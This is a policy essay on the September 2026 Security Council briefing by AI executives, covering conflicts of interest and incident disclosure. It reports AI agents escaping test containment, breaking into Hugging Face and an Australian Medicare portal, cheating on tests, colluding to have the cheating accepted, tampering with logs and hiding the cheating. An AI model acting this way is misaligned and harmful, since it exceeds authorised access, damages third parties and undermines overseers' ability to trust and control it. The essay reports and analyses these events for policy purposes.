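- Andrei Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank, the member Ukraine objected to
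- Román Orús of Multiverse Computing
- Tuka Alhanai of the AI services firm Ghamut
- Awa Bousso Dramé, chief executive of CoastGIS

Three more founded or co-founded a technology business: Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions) and Jian Wang (Alibaba Cloud). In total, 11 of the 40 biographies show a company tie. The true number is probably higher, because a biography of two or three sentences leaves out consultancies, shares and research grants. None of the biographies mentions a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

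The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. This prevents one company from filling the panel with its employees but doesn't limit the industry as a whole, since twenty companies could each have had two employees on it. The nationality limit didn't restrain American companies either, because the four members who work for large American companies count towards Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. The two members listed under the United States are both academics.

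A minority of 11 can't dictate a report, and company researchers know things the other members need. But the panel assesses their employers' products, among other things. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites developers' own publications on models from Meta, Alibaba and Sberbank. When the panel weighs the risks of releasing models for anyone to download, a Meta employee's stake is at least as relevant as his expertise.

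Members have accepted duties beyond the disclosure that the resolution requires. They are UN "experts on mission", who carry out tasks for the organisation without joining its staff. Under the *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), they declare in writing that they will take no instructions about their duties from any government or other outside source. They may not help to manage a business, or hold a financial interest in one, if it could benefit from their UN position. A member in that situation must give up the financial interest or "formally excuse themselves" from the matter.

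This rule ought to affect several members if read strictly. A managing director at a bank that builds AI models, or a founder selling AI services, could plausibly gain from what the panel writes. The Secretary-General decides whether a conflict exists, after consulting the body that appointed the expert. He can ask for a financial statement, but the regulations keep it confidential. The panel's report cites these regulations in its passage on scientific independence and mentions no recusals there.

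The UN has not published the panel members' declarations of interest alongside their biographies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no individual declarations in the July report either. They contrasted this with the European Medicines Agency's searchable database of its experts' declaration forms. They also noted that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They said none of this was evidence of capture. The article disclosed that its publisher had received Omidyar money and that Dignum had served on the High-level Advisory Body.

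The subject came up again on 25 September 2026, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Some such links were already public. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel, and the first donors to his non-profit, LawZero, included the early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. A shared donor is a weaker tie than a salary, and Bengio has often called for more control over AI companies than they wanted. But readers will think worse of a link they learn about from a newspaper than one they find in a published disclosure form, as WHO discovered in 2010.

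### What the Security Council asks of briefers

Neither the Security Council's provisional rules of procedure nor the passages of note 507 on briefings require a briefer to declare an interest. A presidency can still ask in private, and a briefer can volunteer the information.

The regulations for experts on mission don't seem to fill this gap. They cover people whom UN organs designate "to carry out missions or functions", such as the investigators who monitor the Council's sanctions. A guest who speaks for fifteen minutes doesn't obviously fit that description, and nothing suggests that the UN has treated such a guest as an expert on mission. At the September 2026 meeting, Bengio, who spoke as the panel's co-chair, therefore had a duty to disclose his interests to the UN, while the three chief executives apparently had no such duty.

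The Council could add a declaration to note 507 without changing its formal rules, which it last amended in 1982, according to the United Nations. Members could have learned about Google's stake in Anthropic in 2023 and Fei-Fei Li's start-up in 2024 from as little as two lines in a concept note.

### How far the tobacco comparison goes

A stricter approach would keep AI executives out, as Article 5.3 does with tobacco companies. The tobacco rule rests on facts that don't all apply to AI. Cigarettes, used as intended, kill up to half of the long-term smokers who don't quit, so a company that sells more of them does more harm. Governments also had decades of public research on smoking by the time they negotiated the treaty, so they had little to learn from the companies about whether it was dangerous.

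AI is different on both counts. In its report, the UN panel estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and it credits Google DeepMind's AlphaFold with predicting the structures of over 200 million proteins. It also describes serious harms, including deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs. A company can profit from both the benefits and the harms, so its interests partly overlap with the public's. In Crawford and Sobel's model, such an adviser can be worth hearing.

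Governments also lack evidence about AI. According to the United Nations, most member states depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. Tobacco-style rules would forbid the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the voluntary agreements that let a few governments test models before release. A government that adopted those rules before it had a law compelling access to models would lose much of the limited information it has about them.

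Other industries have also claimed that they know most about their product and that it is too useful to treat as an enemy. In 1925, after several workers had died making the additive for leaded petrol, an American oil executive told a government conference that the additive was an "apparent gift of God". The lead and car industries paid for the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, the scientist who was the leading authority on the additive's health effects for roughly the next forty years. He held that ordinary exposure was harmless, and officials relied on him because hardly anyone else had the data. He was wrong, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

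The oil industry's product was even more useful. A 2023 study in *Science* found that most of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. During those years, the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. Tobacco companies, too, presented themselves as partners in 1954, when they promised in newspaper advertisements to cooperate closely with the people who protect public health.

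In AI companies' favour, their executives have warned governments about their own products, sometimes in stronger terms than outside scientists use, whereas tobacco and oil companies mostly played the dangers down. But the public learned the worst about the tobacco companies from documents that courts forced the companies to release 44 years after the 1954 advertisements. AI companies are young and most of their internal records are still private, so the lack of a comparable scandal is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

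These cases undermine the argument that companies should advise because they hold the evidence. Kehoe held the evidence, but governments had no way to get the data without also taking his interpretation of it. Medicine is a closer match for AI than tobacco is, since drugs do a great deal of good and their makers run most of the trials. Regulators require drug companies to submit their results, and they inspect the trial sites. Company scientists can argue their case, but the companies get no vote on approval. Some companies still withhold unfavorable data. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included failing to report safety data on a diabetes drug, as part of a $3 billion settlement. Prosecutors could bring that charge because the company had a legal duty to report the data.

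The Security Council has put no such duty on AI companies, so the tobacco guidelines' ban on contact would suit it badly, though their requirement of openness about any contact would suit it better. AI companies would still influence what the Council hears if their executives were kept out of the chamber. Tucker and colleagues noted that the UN panel warns about developers evaluating their own models but relies heavily on scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them.

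## September 2026: three chief executives brief the Council

Four people briefed the Security Council on AI on 23 September 2026, three of them chief executives of AI companies. Yoshua Bengio spoke first, as co-chair of the UN scientific panel on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke next, in the chamber, and then Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video. No earlier Council meeting on AI had included more than two briefers who worked in the industry.

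The executives described extreme dangers, but most of their requests were modest and technical, such as common tests for AI models and a system for reporting accidents. Bengio, the only briefer without a company, wanted a stronger measure, a licence for frontier AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, opens with the executives pleading with the UN to save the world.

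### Why France called the meeting

France scheduled the briefing for the week when presidents and ministers come to New York for the General Assembly, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's debate mentioned AI, compared with only five delegations four years earlier. The subject had also become more urgent over the summer, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' computers.

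Earlier presidencies had asked broad questions about AI's benefits and risks. France's concept note highlighted malicious use and the danger of losing control of advanced models, Stanciuc reported the day before the meeting. Both dangers are greatest with the most capable models, so the companies that build them were natural briefers on this theme. Stanciuc (2026), citing Security Council Report, writes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI.

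The theme also helped France answer Brazil and Russia, which had both doubted in 2023 that AI was the Council's business. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This argument is narrower than the usual claim that AI affects peace, and harder to dismiss, because the Council has required every state since 2004 to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Loss of control fits the Council's role less neatly, since an AI accident may have no aggressor. But the Council doesn't strictly need an aggressor to act, as it showed in 2014 when it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security.

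Earlier in September, Amodei had urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to Stanciuc, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the idea. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) described both Altman and Amodei as having called for slower development. If France had also heard from Meta, the Council would probably have heard a company argue the other side, as it did with LeCun in 2024. Delangue disagreed with the other two mainly about openness, not speed.

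### Bengio: incident reports and a licence

Bengio's briefing was largely about events that had already happened, whereas his 2025 briefing had mostly covered future possibilities. He told the Council that agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He called these "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human", according to Stanciuc.

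Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. He answered that the behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it. This addresses only part of the suspicion, because independent experts can confirm that agents broke into a company's systems but not why an executive talks about it. A company can profit from a true story about how powerful its models are. For a government deciding what to do, though, whether the story is true matters much more than why it is told. Members could also compare Bengio's words with a written account of the main attack, which his panel had published as the Assembly session opened.

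He was harder on the companies than he had been in 2025. He said they admitted that their products carried catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solution. He also rejected their explanation that competition forces them to move fast. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council. He added, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

This is literally true, since nobody forces OpenAI or Anthropic to train its next model. But a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and investors to its rivals, and the industry might move almost as fast without it. Companies that agree to slow down together avoid that problem but may break competition law. Bengio's point therefore works better as an argument for government action than as an accusation against any one company.

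He described three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was a danger "none can contain alone". He proposed:

- a common definition of an AI incident, and a shared mechanism for reporting incidents;
- international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design;
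- a licensing system for frontier AI.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs an authority's permission before, for example, training or releasing a model above a certain level of capability. Altman, who spoke next, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but by 2025 he had turned against requiring approval before release.

Bengio had an interest in one of his proposals, an international agreement to promote AI that is safe by design, because it could bring money or influence to LawZero, his non-profit. He had no obvious financial interest in licensing, which would mostly burden much larger organisations than his.

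### Altman: evidence of safety before building

"We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the fullest news account of the four briefings, reports that he said companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Aligning a system means making it pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

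As reported, the principle leaves open who would judge the evidence. If each company judged its own evidence, Altman was asking for little more than OpenAI had promised at Seoul in 2024, when it agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks within limits it had set itself. If a government judged the evidence before training began, the principle would amount to a licensing requirement, and Altman and Bengio would be asking for nearly the same thing. A Council member could have learned a lot by asking Altman which he meant.

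He also gave three broader principles: people must stay at the centre of decisions about AI, they should both create and share in the gains from science and growth, and AI should help individuals realise their potential. Nobody on the Council was likely to disagree with these principles, and they don't imply any particular rule.

He was more pointed about power. According to BNN Bloomberg, he said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic processes and accountable governments had to shape them. He reminded members that rival countries that dislike each other have cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology. Clark had made much the same point about private companies in 2023. Saying that labs should not decide alone is a real concession from a chief executive, but it gives up little while no government has the means to take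 those decisions away from him.

Altman's practical proposals were common standards for frontier AI, including standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks; fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents; and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share news of vulnerabilities and threats. The first proposal was familiar, since he had asked the G7 leaders in June for an international forum on testing standards, and OpenAI had been asking for uniform rules in the United States for two years. One set of standards would save OpenAI money wherever it sells its models, and would also help governments that can't afford to write their own.

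The proposal for incident reporting is more credible than the request for standards because it could hurt OpenAI more. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and it would be filing some of the first reports. The added burden would be small, however, because EU and Californian law already required large developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

### Amodei: a narrow ban and common tests

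Amodei began with the benefits of AI. Xinhua reported that he cited a newly discovered molecular machine, announced by Anthropic, which he said could be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. He hedged the claim properly, but it was also good publicity for his company, and diplomats could not assess it during the meeting.

He then warned that people could misuse AI, including to develop biological weapons, and that AI capabilities might advance faster than developers' ability to control them. If managed poorly, he said, AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Clark had not mentioned extinction in 2023, so Anthropic's public message to the Council had become considerably more alarming.

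Amodei made proposals in three areas. In the first, he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties, which include all five permanent members of the Council, from developing such weapons by any method, so this ban would add less to international law than it seems to. The convention's weakness is that it has no inspectors. Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

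A new ban would add something if it put duties on developers, such as testing whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and withholding the model if it can. A ban on misuse alone would apply only to users. Amodei may have picked biological weapons because the United States seemed most likely to agree on that subject. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system.

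His second proposal was for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and check whether others are keeping their commitments. Models are harder to verify than missiles because people can copy them, and a developer can retrain a model after an inspection so that it behaves differently. States might instead monitor the data centres where companies train the largest models, since these sites are big and use a lot of electricity. Either method would require companies, including Anthropic, to let outsiders see things they now keep private.

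Amodei's third proposal was to set common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and to create a system for notifying others of incidents significant to global security. The testing proposal extends Clark's 2023 request that governments learn to test models by asking them to agree on the tests.

Amodei had given the G7 a different message in June, when he reportedly asked for a US-led coalition and a chip trade that excluded China. At the Council, where China was present, he emphasised what all countries could support. The two positions are compatible, since a government can share its best technology with allies and still agree with a rival not to engineer plagues. But a diplomat who heard only one presentation would have had an incomplete idea of what Anthropic wanted.

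The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Washington poses a more serious difficulty for his testing proposal. It would have stopped the US Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators. It is hard to see how the world could agree on testing standards if the country with the leading developers had barred its own regulator from writing them.

### Delangue: open the records

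Delangue spoke last, over a connection that the Associated Press called glitchy. The Council had just heard from the chief executive of the company whose agents had attacked Delangue's company in the best-known incident of the summer.

Citing the attack, he said companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely behind closed doors, and he suggested requiring them to share full agent traces. A trace is a step-by-step record of the commands an agent gave, the files it opened, the replies it received and, with many models, the reasoning it wrote down. Investigators who have the trace can reconstruct an attack without relying on the developer's summary. The proposal therefore directly addresses the problem of companies choosing what to reveal, which neither Altman's standards nor Amodei's tests would fully solve.

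Publishing full traces also has drawbacks. A full trace of a successful attack shows other attackers how to repeat it, and may contain the victim's passwords or private data. Rivals could also use traces to train competing models. OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' raw reasoning from users since 2024 and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Companies could reduce many of these problems by giving full traces to a trusted investigator and publishing edited ones, but Delangue reportedly wanted the traces to help the "global community".

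He saw the main danger as the "asymmetry of powerful AI" rather than powerful AI itself. He meant that attackers may be better equipped than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries may have far more capable systems than anybody else. He proposed greater use of open-source AI to spread capabilities and control more widely.

This is close to what LeCun told the Council in 2024, and both arguments fit the speakers' commercial interests. Hugging Face gains when more developers release their models. Open tools narrow only some of the gaps. They help a small country that can't afford to build its own model, and they help people defend a hospital network, but attackers can use the same tools.

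Delangue also objected to describing AI systems as if they were people and to borrowing images from science fiction. He thought this could make the public more afraid, and that such narratives should not drive decisions. At the same meeting, Barrot compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Delangue had a point about the imagery, but his own company's experience in July was frightening even when described plainly.

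### Where the four agreed and differed

All four briefers, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue, saw serious risks in the rapid development of AI and wanted governments to cooperate on them. They also worried about too much power in too few hands, but differed most sharply over what to do about it. Bengio wanted developers to get permission first, Altman and Amodei wanted shared standards, and Delangue wanted wider access. A licensing system could increase concentration if only the richest developers could obtain a licence, and open release could make misuse easier.

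The three executives' proposals overlapped most on incident reporting, but each executive proposed a different version of it, according to Xinhua's summary of their remarks.

| Briefer | What companies or governments would share | Who would see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio | Incidents that meet a common definition | Participants in a shared mechanism |
| Altman | Classified incidents, plus new vulnerabilities and threats | For vulnerabilities and threats, governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts |
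| Amodei | Incidents significant to global security | Not specified, presumably governments |
| Delangue | Full agent traces | The global community |

If an agent escaped from a test, read a few files on another company's server and then stopped, the developer might never have to tell anyone under Amodei's threshold, since the event hardly threatens global security. Altman's system would probably record it as a minor incident. Under Delangue's, outsiders could read every command the agent gave. Small incidents like this are worth collecting because several together may reveal a fault that a single one does not. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and it publishes them with the names removed. A similar system for AI could give both Altman and Delangue part of what they wanted.

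The briefers' differing interests made the meeting more informative than the earlier ones. Bengio, Hugging Face and the two frontier AI companies stand to gain from different policies, so the four briefers, who all recommended incident reporting, were unlikely to share a selfish reason for doing so. Altman and Amodei agreed on common standards, but their companies would gain from them in the same way, so their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence for such standards than a recommendation from one of them would be.

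However, the briefers had no set time to answer each other. Bengio said that the companies could slow down if they wanted to. Two of the executives he was referring to spoke immediately after him, and Xinhua's summary of their proposals includes neither a slowdown nor a reply to him. Both men had called for slower development earlier that month, so it would have been useful to hear whether they wanted the Council's help in slowing down.

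Xinhua's summary of the three executives' remarks doesn't include military AI either, apart from biological weapons, though Xinhua may have left out a comment on the subject. The Associated Press reported that many governments cared most about whether people or machines should make life-and-death decisions in war. OpenAI and Anthropic knew something about the military market, since the Pentagon had awarded each of them a contract worth up to $200 million in mid-2025.

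### The Chinese companies that were expected

Reuters reported on 22 September that Chinese companies would also speak. According to Stanciuc's account of that report, one of its two sources said DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other Chinese AI companies had been invited. The source did not expect DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to come himself, and warned that the plans could still change at the last minute. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had answered Reuters' questions.

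On the day of the meeting, Chinese state media still expected DeepSeek and Moonshot to attend. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), published by the *Global Times* at 9.11 a.m. New York time, quoted Chinese commentators who welcomed the companies' participation. One of them, the economist Liu Gang, thought it might reflect a broader recognition that AI governance needs all the major technology players. But the French list of speakers that *The Brussels Times* had reported the day before included no Chinese company, and *The Jerusalem Post*'s *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* named only the three Western executives as due to brief.

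DeepSeek and Moonshot did not brief the Council. Shang and Tan named only the other four speakers in their report afterwards, and none of these news reports explains why the Chinese companies were missing.

The absence of Chinese developers affected the substance of the meeting as well as its balance. Common testing standards would need to cover Chinese models, some of which anyone can download, and nobody who builds those models told the Council whether that was feasible. Chen Jing, a commentator in the *Global Times*, suggested that the UN could run a system for reporting vulnerabilities, with technical help from both China and Western countries, much like Altman's secure channels. The Council did not hear whether Chinese companies would support such a system or object to it.

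### What governments did with the warnings

Of the governments quoted in news reports, Britain made the most direct use of the briefings. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that the technology leaders were "telling us in stark terms that it cannot be left to them", and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He said that Britain would make control of AI central to the G20's discussions when it led the group in 2027, and would seek a single set of global standards. According to Shang and Tan, he also wanted governments to ensure that AI companies were transparent and to guard better against accidents.

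Miliband treated the warnings as admissions, and in part they were. But a government could accept that AI companies can't prevent disaster alone and still prefer licensing, liability for damage or stricter national laws to a single set of global standards. The two largest companies at the meeting had just recommended such standards, which suited their business. Miliband's other request, for company transparency, suggests that Britain had not simply adopted the companies' recommendations.

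France wanted more than standards, and Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. He said that the development of AI capabilities had to keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when, he said, the international community had to regulate the atom. That history is less encouraging than he made it sound. The first attempt at international control of atomic energy, an American plan of 1946, failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency did not start work until 1957.

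The United States drew the opposite conclusion from the same briefings. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development or to constrain it" with a new global governance structure. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes him as warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He told other countries that America wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. Some may have doubted this offer, because in June American export controls had led Anthropic to take its newest models offline.

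*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that President Trump had said on the Tuesday that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology while it tried to win the race with China, so Kratsios was probably not responding to the briefers. Two of the best-known executives in American industry told the Council that governments had to set safeguards, and their own government's position stayed the same. This is some evidence against the idea that the companies control American policy on AI, at least when they ask for more regulation.

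China supported global governance of AI but not the form the companies proposed. Ambassador Fu Cong said that each country had the right to choose AI technology, products and services based on its own needs and the market, Shang and Tan's agency reported. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, saying they would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had initiated.

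Some of this overlapped with the briefers' advice. Fu wanted better arrangements for emergency response and cooperation across borders, and he called for open-source AI, as Delangue had. Chinese companies compete largely through open models, so China had its own commercial reason to promote them. Like Kratsios, Fu was mostly repeating an existing position. On 15 September, eight days before the meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had described the UN as the main channel for AI governance.

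Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that states should set the controls at national level. He also wanted dialogue on the subject to be intergovernmental, which would give companies no formal part in it, and based on consensus, which would let Russia block any decision. Liberia was among the members that wanted faster action, and its ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned against letting the consequences of hesitation become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

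The Council had little chance of agreeing on anything binding, because the United States has a veto and had just rejected any new structure. Borenstein and Peltz quoted Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, as saying that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but had not been "kicked out of the car yet".

### Little public criticism of the choice of speakers

The Associated Press and Xinhua reports quote nobody who objected to France's choice of briefers. This is a little surprising, because trade unions and campaign groups had complained loudly about the companies' role at Bletchley in 2023, and the Council heard from three executives and only one independent expert. The critics may have chosen to concentrate on Congress, or may have thought that a speech to the Council matters less than a summit that ends with a joint statement on testing.

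Inside the chamber, Russia perhaps came closest to objecting to the executives' presence when it insisted on dialogue between governments, though it says similar things at most meetings on technology. Bengio's remark about the marketing stunt responded to public suspicion of the companies' warnings, not to criticism of the executives' invitation. Two days after the meeting, newspaper criticism was directed instead at his own UN panel, over its donors' ties to AI companies.

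### What had become of the proposals by December

Incident notification advanced further than anything else the briefers recommended, but the main step towards it was already under way before they spoke. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the meeting that the United States and China had discussed a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz. President Xi Jinping was travelling to Washington for a state visit on the day Amodei asked the Council for a notification system. By 8 October, the Center on International Cooperation had described "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" as one of the period's developments.

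Amodei therefore didn't give the two governments the idea on 23 September. He may have been supporting talks he knew about, or Anthropic may have argued for the mechanism earlier in private. The deal also differs from what all four briefers asked for, because it does not by itself inform anyone outside the two governments. Liberia or Pakistan would still have to learn from the press about another incident like the one in July, which affected a company with users all over the world.

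The Paris Call of 9 November, which all three companies signed, came closest to the proposals on standards because its signatories promised to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise. France had organised both the Council meeting and the Paris Call, so the meeting may have helped it persuade the companies to sign. But France had been building coalitions on AI since at least the Paris summit of February 2025. The Paris Call covers only part of what Altman and Amodei said they wanted, because it has no common test and the United States and China did not sign it.

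António Guterres took up similar themes at the Council on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in a period of rapid technological change. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework for managing them with independent oversight. The wording resembles Altman's and Amodei's proposals, but he had been asking for a UN body on AI before either of them addressed the Council, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they influenced him.

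He also went further than the executives by saying that the companies that build the systems had to be held accountable, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology had been. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," he said. He assigned the work of building cooperation to the Global Dialogue, in which all states take part, and the UN scientific panel, which gives them all the same evidence, rather than to the Security Council.

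Five days after the Council met, Miliband (2026), in *Ed Miliband addresses party conference for first time as Foreign Secretary*, still included AI among Britain's foreign policy aims. His promise about the G20 can't be judged until 2027. It faces the same obstacle as France's proposal did, because the G20 works by consensus and the United States, China and Russia are all members.

Other UN work on AI that autumn did not originate in the executives' briefing. In October the UN announced an initiative on the military uses of AI (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). At the November debate, Guterres said that killer robots "must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026) and repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. He had been calling for such a treaty for years, and none of the executives' reported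 proposals dealt with it.

Bengio's proposal for a licence and Delangue's for mandatory traces seem to have made no progress at the UN by early December. The closest thing to a licence was the MONITOR Act, a US senator's bill that would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Nothing connects the bill to the Council meeting. Altman described approval before release as a disaster in 2025, and he will have to decide whether he still thinks so if Congress takes up the bill.

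## What the companies knew in September 2026 and when it became public

When Altman briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, OpenAI had known for at least six weeks that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government data portal. OpenAI later said it had also stopped training its most capable models three days before the briefing, and it had not yet told the public when he spoke. Governments invite company executives mainly because the companies know things that governments don't. The summer's incidents can be used to check how much of that knowledge executives share in a public briefing.

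| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Mentioned to the Council on 23 September? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 7–13 July | By 30 July | By 30 July | Yes, by Delangue, and by Bengio in general terms |
| Anthropic models reach real systems during security tests | First cases before 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July, with a fuller account by 10 September | None reported, unless Bengio's general remarks included them |
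| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September | None reported |
| OpenAI agents act unexpectedly on US government websites | Summer | Unclear | 25 September | None reported |
| OpenAI model escapes a restricted training environment, and OpenAI pauses training | 20 September; pause until 1 October | 20 September | 25–26 September | None reported, though Altman spoke of slowing down |
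| Anthropic model attacks a real software project in a UK government test | July | Unclear | October, perhaps partly earlier | None reported |
| Anthropic models take unintended actions on real websites | One case in July, others undated | Unclear | 9 October | None reported |

The last column relies on press accounts, which quote only parts of each speech, so "none reported" is weaker than "no".

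### What was already public

Council members had a good source on the Hugging Face attack before anyone briefed them. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, had investigated the agents' behaviour and published a report in August. Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents were working in separate test environments, and within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days working together to get the cheating accepted, and tried to tamper with logs.

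OpenAI still set the limits of that investigation, because it defined the incident as the week of 7 to 13 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes an OpenAI account of five agents that got into the company's own research computers on 19 July, six days after that week ended. OpenAI may have had a sensible reason for treating the two events separately, but an outside investigator can miss a lot if the company chooses the dates.

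Anthropic had disclosed its first incidents on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The company first checked more than 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, by September it had searched 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

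Some of Anthropic's published findings were unflattering. The company reported that its Mythos 5 model still attacked after researchers had edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, and it released the transcript for others to study. In its defence, Anthropic said that each incident involved a single copy of the model, which kept to the exercise it had been given and never hid the evidence.

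Amodei's speech to the Council, as reported, didn't mention any of this. He had no reason to hide what his company had already published, so the fact that a briefer doesn't mention an incident is poor evidence of concealment.

### Australia: 97 days from breach to disclosure

The Australian case is the best documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

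Australians learned of the breach 97 days later, and OpenAI itself did not notice it for up to 55 of those days. The company had logged the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" prompted by the Hugging Face attack. Companies can therefore hold evidence of an incident without knowing what it contains. This weakens the claim that they know what their models are doing, but only OpenAI could have found the breach in those records.

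OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. It wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Waiting had some merit, since an early warning can turn out to be wrong, but a portal with an open weakness is urgent. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its handling of the response. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that the company accepted it should have done more to notify the government promptly.

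For most of the last 13 days, the matter was with the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Technicians confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

The documents also suggest a respectable reason for Altman not to raise the breach in the Council chamber, since doing so might have pre-empted the Australian government's announcement. Government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it himself in New York on the day of the Council meeting. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Albanese told Altman he was disappointed by the late notice.

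That courtesy doesn't explain why 29 days passed before OpenAI wrote to Australia. Altman also met privately with Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to a *Guardian* report relayed by Bot Mutiny. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it by then.

### The pause that Altman did not announce

Stanciuc (2026) summarised Altman's speech in the title *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. OpenAI had apparently already done more than slow down. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an escape on 20 September.

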